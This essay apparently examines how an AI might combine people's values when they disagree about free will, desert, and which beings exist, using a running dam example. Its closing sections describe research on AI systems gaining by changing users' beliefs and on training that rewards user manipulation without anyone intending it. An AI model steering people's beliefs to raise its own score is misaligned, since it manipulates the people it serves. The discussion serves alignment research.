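Sceptics think that nobody has the kind of free will that desert requires. Derk Pereboom, a leading sceptic, argues that determinism would rule it out and that randomness wouldn't restore it, since people don't control how a random event turns out. He denies only what he calls basic desert. People deserve blame in this sense if they deserve it just because they knowingly did wrong, whatever good the blame does and whether or not anyone would agree to a rule that allows it. Sceptics can still accept that a footballer deserves a yellow card, because that kind of desert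 depends on a set of rules that make for better games.

The table shows whether the person in each case deserves punishment, by the standards of each view. For sceptics, that means basic desert.

| Case | Libertarian | Compatibilist | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief plans a burglary and carries it out | Yes | Yes | No |
| A clerk hands over the till at gunpoint | No | No | No |
| A driver hits someone during a first, unforeseeable seizure | No | No | No |
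| Martin kills a friend by his own decision, but scientists would have made him do it if he had decided not to | Disputed | Yes | No |
| Scientists control Plum's reasoning from moment to moment, and he kills White | No | Disputed | No |
| Scientists programmed Plum at birth to reason selfishly, and he kills White | No | Disputed | No |
| Plum's upbringing made it inevitable that he would reason selfishly and kill White | No | Yes | No |
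| Plum is an ordinary man in a deterministic universe, and he kills White | No | Yes | No |

Libertarians and compatibilists agree on the first three cases, which are the kind that courts mostly see. A libertarian judge and a compatibilist judge could sentence people together for a whole career without noticing that they meant different things by "deserve". They would find out if a neuroscientist started controlling defendants, or if they both became convinced that determinism was true. If they accepted determinism, the libertarian would have to conclude that no defendant had ever deserved punishment, while the compatibilist could carry on as before.

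Libertarians are divided over Martin. Some require the ability to have done otherwise, which he seems to lack. Others require only that his decision came from him and not from earlier causes, which it did.

### Plum's four murders

The last four cases make up Pereboom's argument against compatibilism. In each, Plum kills White for personal gain and meets the usual compatibilist conditions. Nobody threatens him, he endorses his own motives, and he would have acted differently if he had seen good enough reasons.

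Pereboom expects nearly everyone to agree that Plum isn't to blame when scientists control his reasoning from moment to moment. He then argues that programming Plum at birth instead makes no important difference, because in both cases something beyond Plum's control determines what he decides. The same is true when his community's training or ordinary causes determine his decision. If nothing relevant changes between the cases, Plum isn't to blame in the ordinary one either.

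Some compatibilists look for a difference between two of the cases. They may say that Plum isn't really an agent in the first case, or that he is excused only because other people are using him. Pereboom answers the second point by replacing the scientists with a machine that came into existence by chance, and he thinks Plum is just as blameless then.

Another compatibilist, Michael McKenna, argues in the opposite direction. He starts with the ordinary man in a deterministic universe and says it is far from obvious that this Plum is blameless. If nothing relevant changes between the cases, it isn't obvious that the manipulated Plum is blameless either. Both philosophers accept that the cases are alike, so they disagree mainly about whether to trust the judgment about the strange case or the one about the familiar case. An AI could not settle that by learning more about brains, because the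 cases already stipulate all the facts about how Plum's brain works.

### A translation or a change of subject

Compatibilism works like the translations of Ana's values into Ben's variables. It moves a value that people attached to a disputed power onto abilities that everyone accepts. Libertarians, compatibilists and sceptics can all find out whether a thief understood what he was doing, whether anyone forced him, and whether he responds to incentives. Compatibilism does very well if judged only as a shared vocabulary.

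Critics of compatibilism say that it changes the subject. Kant called this sort of solution a "wretched subterfuge", because it keeps the word "freedom" and drops what people wanted from it. The test given earlier for translations was to ask believers whether everything on the other person's list could be present while the thing they valued was missing. A libertarian would say yes and point to the ordinary Plum, who has every ability on the compatibilist's list and still, on the libertarian view, doesn't deserve punishment. By that test, libertarian desert has no compatibilist counterpart. As with the angry spirit and the loud river, the two variables agree in ordinary conditions and differ when somebody interferes.

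Manuel Vargas, who calls his view revisionism, accepts most of this criticism. He separates what people now mean by responsibility from what they ought to mean by it. He thinks ordinary ideas of responsibility contain libertarian elements, and that we lack good reason to believe in the powers those elements require. But he thinks we should revise the idea and keep the practice, much as scientists kept the word "atom", which once meant something indivisible, after learning that atoms can be split. He argues that praise and blame help people notice moral reasons and act on them, and that this justifies a practice in which some people deserve blame.

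This answers the charge of changing the subject by admitting it and giving a reason for the change. But the reason comes from the effects of blame, and people who want a murderer to suffer simply because he deserves it don't care about those effects. Vargas is offering them a replacement for their value. Somebody could make Ana a similar offer by admitting that there is no spirit but arguing that the customs around the pool are worth keeping because they do the village good. She might accept, but an AI would be wrong to record the replacement as what she had wanted all along.

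### What people say about a determined killer

Whether compatibilism translates what ordinary people mean depends on how they use "deserve", so researchers have asked them. In *For Whom Does Determinism Undermine Moral Responsibility?*, Hannikainen, Machery and colleagues (2019) surveyed 5,268 people in 20 countries and 16 languages. Each participant read either Martin's story or Bill's. In Bill's, everything in the universe is completely caused by what happened before it, and Bill, who wants to be with his secretary, plants a bomb that kills his wife and three children. Participants said whether the killer acted freely, then rated his control, his blame and the punishment he deserved from 1 to 7.

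| | Martin | Bill |
|---|---|---|
| Acted freely | 82% | 47% |
| Control | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| Blame | 5.9 | 4.7 |
| Punishment | 6.0 | 5.0 |

On average, people rated Bill's control below the midpoint and his punishment well above it. This may show a value persisting after its basis has gone, but the low control ratings and high punishment ratings may come from different people. Participants who rated Bill's control higher also tended to blame him more.

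The figures also leave out many people who couldn't or wouldn't imagine determinism. In a comprehension check, 31% of those who read about Bill denied that earlier events had brought about the murder, and Hannikainen and colleagues excluded them from the main results. This may have removed the people most attached to libertarian free will, which would make the remaining sample look more compatibilist than people in general.

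In the Americas, Europe and the Middle East, people judged Martin much more harshly than Bill, and differences in how much control they thought each man had statistically accounted for 41% to 66% of the gap. In mainland China, Hong Kong, India and Indonesia, people gave the two killers similar blame and punishment. Hannikainen and colleagues link this to earlier evidence that people in Asia more often explain actions by the situation than by the person's character, so both killers may have seemed to be under outside pressure. The stories also differ in length and motive, which may have contributed to the gap in the other regions. Still, an AI that learned the meaning of "deserve" from Americans would probably misjudge what people in Hong Kong mean by it.

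Participants who did better on a short test of whether they question their first answers were slightly more inclined to excuse Bill, both in Asia and elsewhere. For anyone who wants an AI to work out what people would think on reflection, this is weak evidence that they would move away from compatibilism. The correlation between test scores and blame was −0.12, which accounts for between 1% and 2% of the variation, and it compares different people rather than the same people before and after reflecting.

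People also answer differently depending on how abstract the question is. The survey article *Do we have (in)compatibilist intuitions?* describes an experiment in which Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe used a similar universe. Asked whether anyone there could be fully morally responsible, 86% of participants said no. Asked about a man there who had burned down his house with his family inside, 72% said he was fully responsible. Later studies have repeated the pattern. An AI would therefore record most people as believing that determinism excuses everyone if it asked for general principles, but not if it asked about cases.

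One possible explanation is that the wish to blame comes before the beliefs that justify it. *Forget the Folk* reports an experiment in which participants read an argument for either determinism or indeterminism. In both groups, most said that what they had read was compatible with free will. The researchers think that people may have been protecting their belief in moral responsibility. If so, the value doesn't depend on the belief in the way that an AI correcting beliefs would assume, because people who lose one justification will find another.

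That would be a fact about psychology and wouldn't show that people are right to go on blaming. Plenty of people who don't believe in ghosts still avoid graveyards at night. Sceptics can interpret the answers as showing that blaming Bill is a similar habit, while compatibilists can interpret them as showing that people are sensibly ignoring an irrelevant fact about the history of the universe.

### What happens when belief in free will weakens

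Surveys about imaginary universes don't follow people who have actually changed their minds, so psychologists have tried to weaken people's belief in free will and measure what else changes. Shariff, Greene and colleagues (*Free Will and Punishment*, 2014) distinguished retribution, which makes offenders suffer because they deserve it, from punishment meant to bring benefits such as deterrence. They expected only support for retribution to depend on belief in free will.

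The researchers first gave a questionnaire to 244 Americans. Those who believed more strongly in free will supported retribution more, but did not give more support to punishment justified by its benefits. The link with retribution was modest, at 0.24 where 1 is a perfect match, and fell to 0.16 after the researchers controlled for age, religion, politics and similar factors.

Next, 46 students read a passage from a book by the biologist Francis Crick. Half read one that rejected free will, and the rest read one on another subject. They then acted as jurors in the case of a man who had beaten someone to death. They read that a treatment would almost certainly stop him from offending again and that locking him up afterwards would deter nobody else, so any further time in prison could only be retribution. Students who had read the neutral passage recommended an average of about ten years in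 prison after the treatment, and those who had read the passage against free will recommended about five.

In a similar experiment with 88 students, those who read articles on brain research that never mentioned free will also chose shorter sentences and blamed the man less. Finally, students on a ten-week neuroscience course recommended shorter sentences at the end than at the start. Students on a geography course changed less, but the difference between the two courses could easily have been due to chance, so this is weak evidence. These figures come from the original article, for which the journal later published a *Corrigendum*.

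Taken at face value, the results suggest that people care less about desert when their belief in free will weakens. But the students who had just read that free will is an illusion still wanted to keep a harmless man in prison for about five years.

Later work gives reasons for doubt. *Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences* (Genschow, Cracco and colleagues, 2022) combined 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. Messages against free will reduced belief in it by only 0.29 standard deviations. If beliefs follow a normal curve, about 61% of people who hadn't received such a message would believe in free will more strongly than the average person who had. Across nine experiments on punishment, the average effect was a reduction of 0.15 standard deviations, with plausible values from a reduction of 0.36 to an increase of 0.07. Effects tended to appear in small experiments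 but not in large ones. Adjusting for this pattern lowered the estimate to zero, though the researchers warn that nine experiments are too few for the adjustment to be reliable.

The best-known claim in this field, that reading arguments against free will makes people cheat, has also held up poorly. In *Does encouraging a belief in determinism increase cheating?*, Nadelhoffer, Levy and colleagues (2020) closely repeated the original 2008 study and describe their efforts as "largely unsuccessful". In *Are post-error adjustments influenced by beliefs in free will?*, another team reports that Crick's text lowered belief in free will about as much as in an earlier experiment, but had no effect on the behaviour measured in that experiment, how much people slow down after a mistake.

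The experiments don't show that desert survives the loss of belief in free will, because they could hardly have detected the effect one would expect. If the link in Shariff and colleagues' questionnaire were entirely causal, a drop of 0.29 standard deviations in belief would reduce support for retribution by about 0.29 × 0.24, or 0.07 standard deviations. An experiment would need roughly 6,400 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. By the same calculation, the effect on Shariff and colleagues' 46 students, 0.82 standard deviations, looks far too large to result from a small change in belief. The experiments also provide almost no evidence about people who give up the belief entirely.

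It isn't clear that reading a text against free will changes what people believe. Genschow, Protzko and Braem (2026), in *Does reading an anti-free will text affect beliefs related to free will*, found that people who had read such a text reported less belief in free will on the same day, the next day and a week later. But when the researchers made sure that participants didn't connect the later questionnaire with the earlier reading, the lasting effect disappeared. Some participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

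Genschow, Cracco and colleagues found that messages against free will also reduced belief in dualism, the view that the mind or soul is separate from the body, and increased belief in fate. The effect on dualism is hardly surprising, since Crick's book argues against the soul as well, but any later change in behaviour could come from either belief. *It Is Belief in Dualism, and Not Free Will*, a modified replication of an earlier study of helping, reports in its title that dualism was the better predictor. If belief in free will is this hard to separate from related beliefs in an experiment designed to do so, an AI would struggle to predict what Ana would want if only her belief in the spirit changed, as the plan requires.

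### People who leave a religion

Losing a religion is a larger and more lasting change than reading a passage by Crick. In *Religious residue*, the psychologist Daryl Van Tongeren and his colleagues report three studies comparing people who are religious, people who used to be and people who never were, using nationally representative samples from the United States, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Hong Kong. They found that parts of people's religious psychology and behaviour, which they call a residue, persisted after people stopped identifying with a religion.

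Values seem to follow the same pattern. According to The Conversation's *Faith still shapes morals and values*, in which the researchers summarise their work on Americans, people who have left a religion are closer in their morals and values to religious people than to other nonreligious people. The effect is strongest among former evangelical Protestants. The longer ago people left, the more they resemble those who were never religious.

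This is better evidence that values can outlive a change of world model, and it suggests that the answer depends on how long after the change we check. An AI might predict that Ana would still want to protect the pool a year after losing her belief but would no longer care after thirty years. It isn't obvious which date the AI should use.

Losing a belief doesn't always leave a person with the values of someone who never held it. *Religious Dones Become More Politically Liberal After Leaving Religion* (2025), using data from 11,017 people in three countries, reports that adults who had left a religion were more liberal than religious adults. When the researchers pooled their samples, the leavers were also more liberal than adults who had never been religious. The dam example assumes that losing a belief does have this effect when it gives the corrected Ana the same row as Ben.

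The evidence is a weak test of what happens when people lose belief in an object, partly because leaving a religion isn't the same as ceasing to believe. Van Tongeren told the John Templeton Foundation, in *Here's How Religion Imprints Us Even When We Walk Away*, that some Americans stopped calling themselves evangelicals after the 2016 election but privately still believed in God. Their values may have lasted because they still believed.

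Some of the values may also never have depended on religion. Part of the evidence for a residue is that people who leave a religion often keep volunteering. But Emma Young, writing for the British Psychological Society, pointed out that many people who aren't religious volunteer too, and that being a volunteer may be an identity of its own. In that case, the value hasn't outlived its object. Religion may have introduced people to a value that didn't depend on it, as Ana's grandmother might have taught her to love the pool by telling her about the spirit.

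### Punishment if nobody deserves it

The practical question is what a society should do with a value once it doubts the value's object. Daniel Dennett, a compatibilist, and Gregg Caruso, a sceptic, debated this in their book *Just Deserts* (2021). Dennett, like Caruso, rejected retribution for its own sake, so their positions are closer than the labels suggest. But he thought that adults who can control themselves deserve to be held to account. In his example, if you break a promise without an excuse, I am right to blame you, because people can live together only if they can rely on one another. He also thought that a society that gave up punishment and desert would lose the security that laws provide.

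Caruso replies that this is a justification by results, and that Dennett has therefore given up basic desert and kept only the word "deserve". He thinks keeping the word is dangerous, because the public hears it in the old sense and supports harsher prisons than any benefit could justify. Dennett answered that the word has a good ordinary sense, to which philosophers have added an impossible one. Much of this dispute is about how people understand the word. If most people hear basic desert when a judge says "you deserve this", then they misunderstand a compatibilist judge even when the sentence is right.

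Caruso and Dennett also disagreed about luck. Caruso argues that nobody chooses the genes, parents and neighbourhood that shape their character, and that early disadvantages tend to build up. Dennett thought that luck roughly evens out over a life, and that most people become competent enough to be fairly held responsible. That part of the argument depends on facts about poverty and crime, so evidence could change it.

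Caruso defends replacing punishment with a model based on quarantine, which Pereboom had proposed earlier. A carrier of a deadly disease has done nothing wrong, yet the state may isolate them to protect others. It must restrict them no more than necessary, treat them decently and try to make them well. Caruso would treat dangerous offenders in the same way and spend more on addressing the social causes of crime. Critics object that the model could allow the state to detain dangerous people who haven't committed a crime, and that it treats competent adults as patients. Caruso replies to the first objection that nobody can predict crime well enough to justify such a loss of liberty.

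The two would recommend similar reforms in most cases, and their reasons would conflict only over suffering that does no good to anyone. Shariff and colleagues' story of the treated killer is such a case. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe had to decide whether to keep him in prison. Ana, a libertarian about free will, wants ten more years. Chloe, a sceptic, wants none. Ben, if he agrees with Dennett, has to ask whether freeing this man would weaken the practice of punishing murder. An AI that scored the options by each person's own beliefs would count Ana's wish in full, although it rests on a power that Ben thinks nobody needs and Chloe thinks nobody has. An AI that corrected Ana's beliefs would have to be sure that she was wrong about free will, and then guess whether she would stop wanting retribution, as Shariff and colleagues' results suggest, or find a new justification for it.

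Caruso also has an argument that doesn't depend on settling whether we have free will. Punishment harms people on purpose, so those who want to inflict it need strong proof that it is deserved, much as prosecutors need proof beyond reasonable doubt. He thinks no theory of free will comes close to that standard. The retributivist can reply that letting a murderer go unpunished also wrongs the victim, so doubt counts on both sides. But if Ana is wrong about free will, a man who is no longer dangerous spends ten years in prison for nothing, whereas if she is wrong about the spirit, the valley gets a slightly worse dam.

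## Who is counted when people disagree about who exists

The totals for the dam so far include only three people's scores. If Ana is right, a fourth party lives in the pool and has more to lose than any of them. People disagree in the same way about embryos, which some believe have souls, and about ancestors, nations, animals and AI systems. An AI that combines interests has to start with a list of who has them, and people who disagree about what exists will make different lists.

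### Counting Ana's concern or counting the spirit

Ana's row of 0, 90, 100 already reflects her concern for the spirit. An AI that adds this row takes account of how much Ana cares, as it would if she cared about a football club. Counting the spirit itself means giving it its own row, so that its loss matters even if nobody in the valley cares about it. The table is based on the assumptions that a spirit would score the options exactly as Ana does, and that Ana would score them 100, 80, 0 if she thought only of her own benefit.

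| Rows the AI adds | Dam at the pool | Dam upstream | No dam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | 200 | 240 | 100 |
| Three people and one spirit | 200 | 330 | 200 |
| Three people and 15 spirits | 200 | 1,590 | 1,600 |
| Three people, with Ana thinking only of herself | 300 | 230 | 0 |
| Three people, with Ana thinking only of herself, and one spirit | 300 | 320 | 100 |

In the original rows, the upstream dam leads having no dam by 140 points. Each spirit added gives 90 points to the upstream dam and 100 to having no dam, so the lead shrinks by 10. The two options tie at 14 spirits, and having no dam wins if there are more. If the spirits are the valley's ancestors, there could easily be more than 14.

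Fifteen new neighbours who shared Ana's scores would have the same effect without adding any spirits. If the AI counts only people's concern, the spirit's protection depends on how many people believe in it and how much they care.

### Preferences about what others get

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that a sum of preferences should leave out concerns like Ana's. In an essay in The New York Review of Books, he compared two law school applicants. The University of Texas refused Sweatt because he was Black, and the University of Washington rejected DeFunis although it would have accepted a minority applicant with his record. Dworkin thought that only Texas had violated an applicant's rights, and he was trying to explain why. But Texas could have argued that segregation raised total welfare, for instance because former students would stop giving money if the school admitted a Black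 applicant.

Chang's *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000) sets out Dworkin's answer, which is to count people's personal preferences but not their external ones. A personal preference is for one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, and an external preference is about what other people get. A white applicant might favour segregation because it improves his own chances, which is personal, or because he despises Black people, which is external. Dworkin called including both "a form of double counting", because a Black applicant would then lose out to people who want his place and also to people who dislike him. He would also leave out kindly external preferences, such as special pleasure in the success of people like oneself.

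The philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that ignoring these preferences looks more like undercounting the people who hold them. Chang agrees that "double counting" persuades only those who already think external preferences shouldn't count. Dworkin later said that the phrase only summarised his fuller argument, which concerns a Nazi who wants Jews to have fewer of their preferences satisfied. The sum of preferences rests on the principle that everyone's preferences matter equally, so it can't treat the Nazi's denial of that principle as just another preference. Chang points out that this reasoning would exclude every preference based on a rival moral theory, including egalitarian ones. The legal scholar C. Edwin Baker would exclude only preferences that deny people's equal worth, and Ana's concern for the spirit doesn't do that.

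Under Dworkin's wider rule, the AI would probably remove Ana's concern, leaving her with 100, 80 and 0 points. The dam at the pool then wins with 300 points, as it did when the AI corrected her belief, although Dworkin's rule doesn't require judging her wrong.

The rule is much safer for Sweatt than for the spirit. Sweatt has his own row, so his loss still counts when the AI ignores what other people feel about him. If the AI removes Ana's concern, the spirit's loss appears nowhere unless the spirit has its own row, in which case the upstream dam wins by 320 to 300. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, the lawyer Michael Winger made the related objection that welfare programmes and charity must depend on external preferences. Dworkin could answer that poor people's own needs count whether or not anyone sympathises with them. But animals and people not yet born may have no row, so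 only other people's concern may represent them. Ignoring external preferences is therefore fair only if the list of parties is already complete.

### Voting on the list

Ana, Ben and Chloe could vote on whether to include the spirit, and the proposal would lose two to one. Ana can object that the party with the most at stake had no vote. If the spirit voted for its own inclusion, the result would be a tie, and a second spirit voting the same way would create a majority for inclusion. Someone therefore has to decide who votes before anyone can vote on the list of who is counted, and an earlier vote about who votes has the same problem.

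One principle from democratic theory is that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say. Ana and Ben would still apply it differently, because they disagree about whether there is anyone in the pool for a dam to affect.

An AI can't work out whose values to count simply by asking people, since it needs to know whom to ask. Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, draws on work by Baum to argue that an AI's designers must themselves decide whose views or interests to include, how to identify them and how to combine them.

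### Only people who are alive now

The simplest way to settle the first question is by convention. Coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's plan for an AI to do what people would want if they knew more, covers all living humans. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* defends this choice as a Schelling point, an option that stands out enough for people to settle on it without negotiating. Some defenders add that humans are a natural coalition because they have to cooperate with each other to decide what a powerful AI will care about, but don't need animals' cooperation.

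On this view, animals get protection through people who care about them. A small minority that strongly opposed cruelty could prevail over a majority that gained little from it. Yudkowsky also considers two other reasons for leaving animals out: we might be wrong that their interests matter, and their extrapolated wishes might be horrifying. But he recognises that the same reasons would allow an AI's builders to extrapolate only themselves. His case therefore relies mostly on fairness between humans. He thinks people who care about animals should use some of their own influence to protect them, because a rule that favoured animals from the start would seem unjust to people who don't care.

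For Ana, this means that one row has to represent both her and the spirit. If she uses it to protect the spirit, her own interest in a dam counts for little in the total, while Ben can use his whole row for himself. Ben would say this is fair, because protecting the spirit is just one of the things Ana wants.

Counting only living humans also assumes an answer to disputed questions about what exists. One reason given for leaving out the dead is that the physicist Leo Szilard "won't rise from the grave and rebuke us". The N'djuka survivors of Moiwana might disagree, because they feared that the unburied dead would make them ill. People who believe that a human life begins at conception would say that "all living humans" includes embryos. One argument on the page for including very young children is that they will be present in the future, which is also true of many embryos.

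A commenter on the page doubts that this boundary stands out enough to prevent disputes. Others might argue for including everyone who has ever lived, future generations, or every creature whose wishes an AI could extrapolate. The commenter adds that if the aim is to avoid conflict, it might make more sense to give each person enough influence to keep them cooperating. Equal shares would greatly reduce the influence of the researchers and investors whose support an AI project needs. But weighting people by power would give Ana even less influence if the water company were paying for the AI.

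Yudkowsky also worries that 90% of people, even after extrapolation, might approve of creating artificial people and hurting them. He suggests using the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors to decide whether to accept the result. If it is rejected, the AI tries again without the parts of anyone's wishes that would ignore other people if given unchecked power. If the second result is rejected too, the AI shuts down safely. This protects artificial people only if the contributors care about them.

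### Every being that might be sentient

Moret wants an AI to extrapolate the wishes of all sentient beings, meaning those that can have good or bad experiences. He compares the human-only plan with extrapolating the wishes of only men, or of only the chief executive of the company that builds the AI. The chief executive might come to care about everybody equally after enough reflection, but we would still reject the plan because he might not. Moret thinks animals have even more to fear from a human-only plan, since people already cause farmed animals immense suffering for small benefits. He is also concerned about sentient computer programs, which would be easy to copy and could therefore suffer in enormous numbers.

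Moret's list includes every being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient. Yudkowsky points out that we may be wrong about animals, but Moret argues that this is not a good enough reason to exclude them, because some chance of harming someone is worse than none. Everyone agrees that animals exist, so any doubt is about whether they feel anything, whereas the doubt about Ana's spirit is whether it exists, since the spirit she describes would certainly have feelings. Moret's argument depends only on the chance of harm, so it is hard to see why it would cover a snail and not a spirit, unless the chance that the spirit exists is negligible, as Ben would say.

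An AI could avoid this all-or-nothing choice by weighting each disputed being by the probability that it exists and can feel. If it used one-third, the average of the three people's probabilities for the spirit, 15 spirits would count as five, and building neither dam would win only if there were more than 42 spirits. But the AI would still have to choose whose probability to use, and beliefs in very large numbers of beings could still decide the outcome. At a probability of one in a thousand, more than 14,000 spirits would stop both dams, and someone who thought every stone in the river had its own spirit could easily believe in that many. A common scale doesn't prevent this, because it limits how much each being can have at stake but not how many beings a belief can add. The AI could cap the total weight of disputed beings, though any particular cap would be arbitrary.

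Sentient computer programs raise the same problem because people could make them on purpose. If the water company built three that scored the options as Ben does, the dam at the pool would beat the upstream dam by 500 points to 480. Moret considers an AI whose goal is to satisfy whoever exists after it acts, which it could abuse by creating vast numbers of minds that are easy to please. He proposes that the AI should serve the beings that exist at each moment and add new ones as they come into existence. Existing beings would foresee how new minds would affect their influence, and could refuse to let the AI create them. That would not stop the water company from building its programs unless the AI also controlled what other people built.

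Moret doubts whether anyone should try to carry out his plan. An AI that tried to benefit digital minds might create huge numbers of them and then misjudge their suffering, which would be worse than never creating them. People who wanted only humans counted might also react in ways that left animals worse off.

### Nations and other groups

Some people would count their nation as a party, with interests distinct from those of its citizens. The best case for doing so comes from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, whose *Group Agency* (2011) argues, without appealing to anything mysterious, that some groups are agents over and above their members. *Group Responsibility* (List 2019) defines an agent as something that represents how things are, has goals for how they should be, and acts on those goals in line with what it represents. Companies, courts, churches and states can all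 meet these conditions.

List's main example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which sank in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found carelessness at every level of the company that ran it, but the courts held no individual responsible to a degree that matched the harm. If the company was an agent, it could bear the remaining responsibility. The philosopher Anthony Quinton had argued that talk of a group's attitudes is only a way of talking about its members, so "the working class is determined" means that most workers are. List accepts that this may be right for a loosely connected group such as a social class, but not for an organised one.

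By this standard, a state can be an agent, but a people with no way of making decisions together can't. A national essence is even further from qualifying, because believers think it would survive the loss of every law and institution, while a group agent needs some such organisation. List and Pettit therefore give Ben a reason to recognise a state as a party, but no reason to recognise the essence that someone else thinks the state exists to protect.

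A people without a state could try to organise itself. In Pettit's theory, a set of individuals becomes a corporate person by undertaking to reason together. Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, asks how they could do this collectively if they weren't already an agent. In practice, the puzzle is that someone has to decide who belongs to the nation before its members can organise, much as someone has to decide who can vote before a vote is held.

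Even if a group is an agent, it may not deserve a row of its own. List asks whether groups that can be responsible should also have rights of their own, and gives a qualified no. Many philosophers accept normative individualism, the view that only individual people matter in the end. *Social groups and normative individualism* accepts this view but questions whether it settles what should count in every evaluation. For example, the valley's council might need a seat in negotiations because that serves its residents, even if the council's losses matter only through the residents' losses. Giving the council a row would count some residents' interests twice. Ben and Chloe could exploit this by founding three associations with Ben's scores, which would help the dam at the pool as much as the water company's three programs.

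### Speaking for a being that others deny

Unlike a council, animals and spirits can't appoint a spokesperson or dismiss one who misrepresents them, so someone else has to act as their proxy, as the guardians of New Zealand's Whanganui River do. Ben can check some of what a proxy for a herd of pigs claims, such as whether the pigs are limping, but he knows of no way to check what the spirit wants. If the AI gave Ana an extra row for every spirit she reported, it would reward her for reporting more of them. Even honest elders might disagree about whether the spirit would tolerate the upstream dam, and the AI would need some view about spirits to choose between them.

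Limiting each believer to one extra row would stop the number of rows from growing without end, but it would still give each believer twice as much influence as each nonbeliever. Chloe might reasonably ask why nobody adds a row for her dead grandmother, who always wanted electricity.

Ana could instead act as the spirit's proxy without the spirit getting its own row of scores. She could speak for it while the three were listing the options, object to plans and suggest alternatives. The AI would then add only the three people's scores. This doesn't require Ben to accept that the spirit exists, and it might produce a better upstream plan. But the spirit's interests would affect the totals only through Ana's own scores and any changes she persuaded Ben and Chloe to make to theirs.

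## Would an AI gain by changing what people believe?

So far, the AI in the dam example has had to choose for people with settled beliefs. But an AI that talked to Ana, Ben and Chloe every day could also change their beliefs, and it could often get a higher total that way.

Range scaling gives each person's favourite option 100 points, so an option can get at most 300 points from three people, and only if it is everyone's favourite. While Ana believes in the spirit and the others don't, the best total is 240, for the upstream dam. If the AI persuades Ana that there is no spirit, her row becomes 100, 80, 0 and the dam at the pool gets 300. If it persuades Ben and Chloe to see the river as Ana does, all three rows become 0, 90, 100 and having no dam gets 300.

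The AI gains 60 points whether or not there is a spirit in the pool, so its best plan is the easier one, which is usually to persuade the minority. If 50 of the valley's 1,000 people believed in the spirit, the AI would need to persuade 50 people instead of 950.

Other scales have the same effect. When everyone agrees, the best Borda count rises from 4 to 6. With variance scaling, the best total rises from 1.37 to about 2.89 if Ana loses her belief, or 2.45 if Ben and Chloe gain it. The total is higher when Ana loses her belief only because of how the three people space their scores.

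### Whose scores count, and when

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalize this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Standard models of an AI that plans ahead use one fixed function to reward its actions. In their model, the function depends on the person's cognitive state, which includes beliefs, emotions and preferences, and the AI's actions can change that state.

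In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a recommender system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first one at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one at 100, so his total rating is positive from the third one onwards. Bob would never want to see such material before this change, but always would afterwards. The same ratings could describe a reluctant pupil who comes to love the piano, although the original judgment seems more trustworthy in Bob's case. They conclude that the mathematics alone may not be enough to decide whose judgment should count.

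The dam example shows how much that choice matters. Suppose the AI adds up everyone's scores for the state of the river once a year for ten years. Suppose also that persuading people takes a year and always works, and that nobody builds a dam during that year. The table gives the ten-year totals under three rules about which scores to use.

| Plan | Scores people hold at the time | Scores they end up with | Scores they start with |
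|---|---|---|---|
| Build upstream at once | 2,400 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Persuade Ana, then build at the pool | 2,800 | 2,700 | 1,900 |
| Persuade Ben and Chloe, and build nothing | 2,800 | 3,000 | 1,000 |

If the AI uses the scores people hold at the time, persuasion lowers its score in the first year but raises its total over any period of four years or more. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for cases with two possible states of mind and a permanent change from one to the other. If the best long-run average score is higher after the change than without it, an AI that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change.

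If the AI uses the scores people end up with, persuading Ben and Chloe is worthwhile even over a single year, because they then approve in hindsight of the year without a dam. If it uses the scores people start with, neither campaign is worthwhile. Demski's proposal works like this last rule when people use their present beliefs to score the AI's plans, including its plans to persuade them.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules and find flaws in all of them. An AI that looked only one step ahead would not spend a year persuading Ana. But short-sighted systems can still gain by influencing people, as when a website uses clickbait that gets clicks today but loses readers' trust later. The AI could also use the scores people would have had if it had never existed, or accept only plans that let beliefs develop as they would have without it. This last rule might forbid almost everything.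 For example, the AI couldn't build the upstream dam, because Ana might change her mind if the dam stood for years and no angry spirit sent a flood.

Under the most cautious rule, the AI may follow a plan only if people would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing in every state of mind they could reach. The upstream dam scores 240 against 100 for no dam on the present scores, and 230 against 0 if Ana loses her belief. But it scores 270 against 300 if Ben and Chloe come to share Ana's view, so the AI would have to do nothing. Carroll and colleagues accept that their rule often has this result, and suggest that in such cases people should reconsider whether to build the system.

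Correcting for people's false beliefs before adding their scores mostly removes an AI's incentive to change those beliefs. An AI that already uses Ana's corrected row gets 300 for the dam at the pool whatever she believes. But the real Ana would be miserable once somebody built it, and an AI that also counted her distress would have a reason to talk her out of her belief to spare her.

### How training could create the incentive by accident

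Nobody has to choose one of these rules. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers software that recommends news and scores well when it predicts what users will click. It can raise its score by learning more about its users or by making them easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive to change users hidden if the training method doesn't lead the software to act on it.

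Researchers tested when such incentives stay hidden, using a simple game with two moves, "defect" and "cooperate". Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round, but cooperating adds a full point to the next round. The researchers trained programs to care only about the current round, and with ordinary training the programs defected, as intended. They then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Many programs then cooperated, because copies that happened to cooperate tended to have higher scores when the copies were compared, and so survived.

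In a simulated news service, the same technique improved the software's accuracy faster, but also changed users' interests faster and further. After a few hundred steps, the service typically had only one type of user left. The extra change appeared only in software that was more than 60% accurate, so a weak system could pass a safety check that a stronger version would fail. The simulation doesn't show how easily real people change, because Krueger and colleagues programmed the simulated users to become more interested in whatever they saw.

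Something similar could happen with advice about dams. Suppose a company runs copies of an assistant in twenty valleys, and each year replaces the copies in the valleys where residents are least satisfied. If one copy's way of talking happened to gradually weaken minority beliefs, its valley would score 300 instead of 240, and the company would use that copy elsewhere. This could happen without the company or the software planning it.

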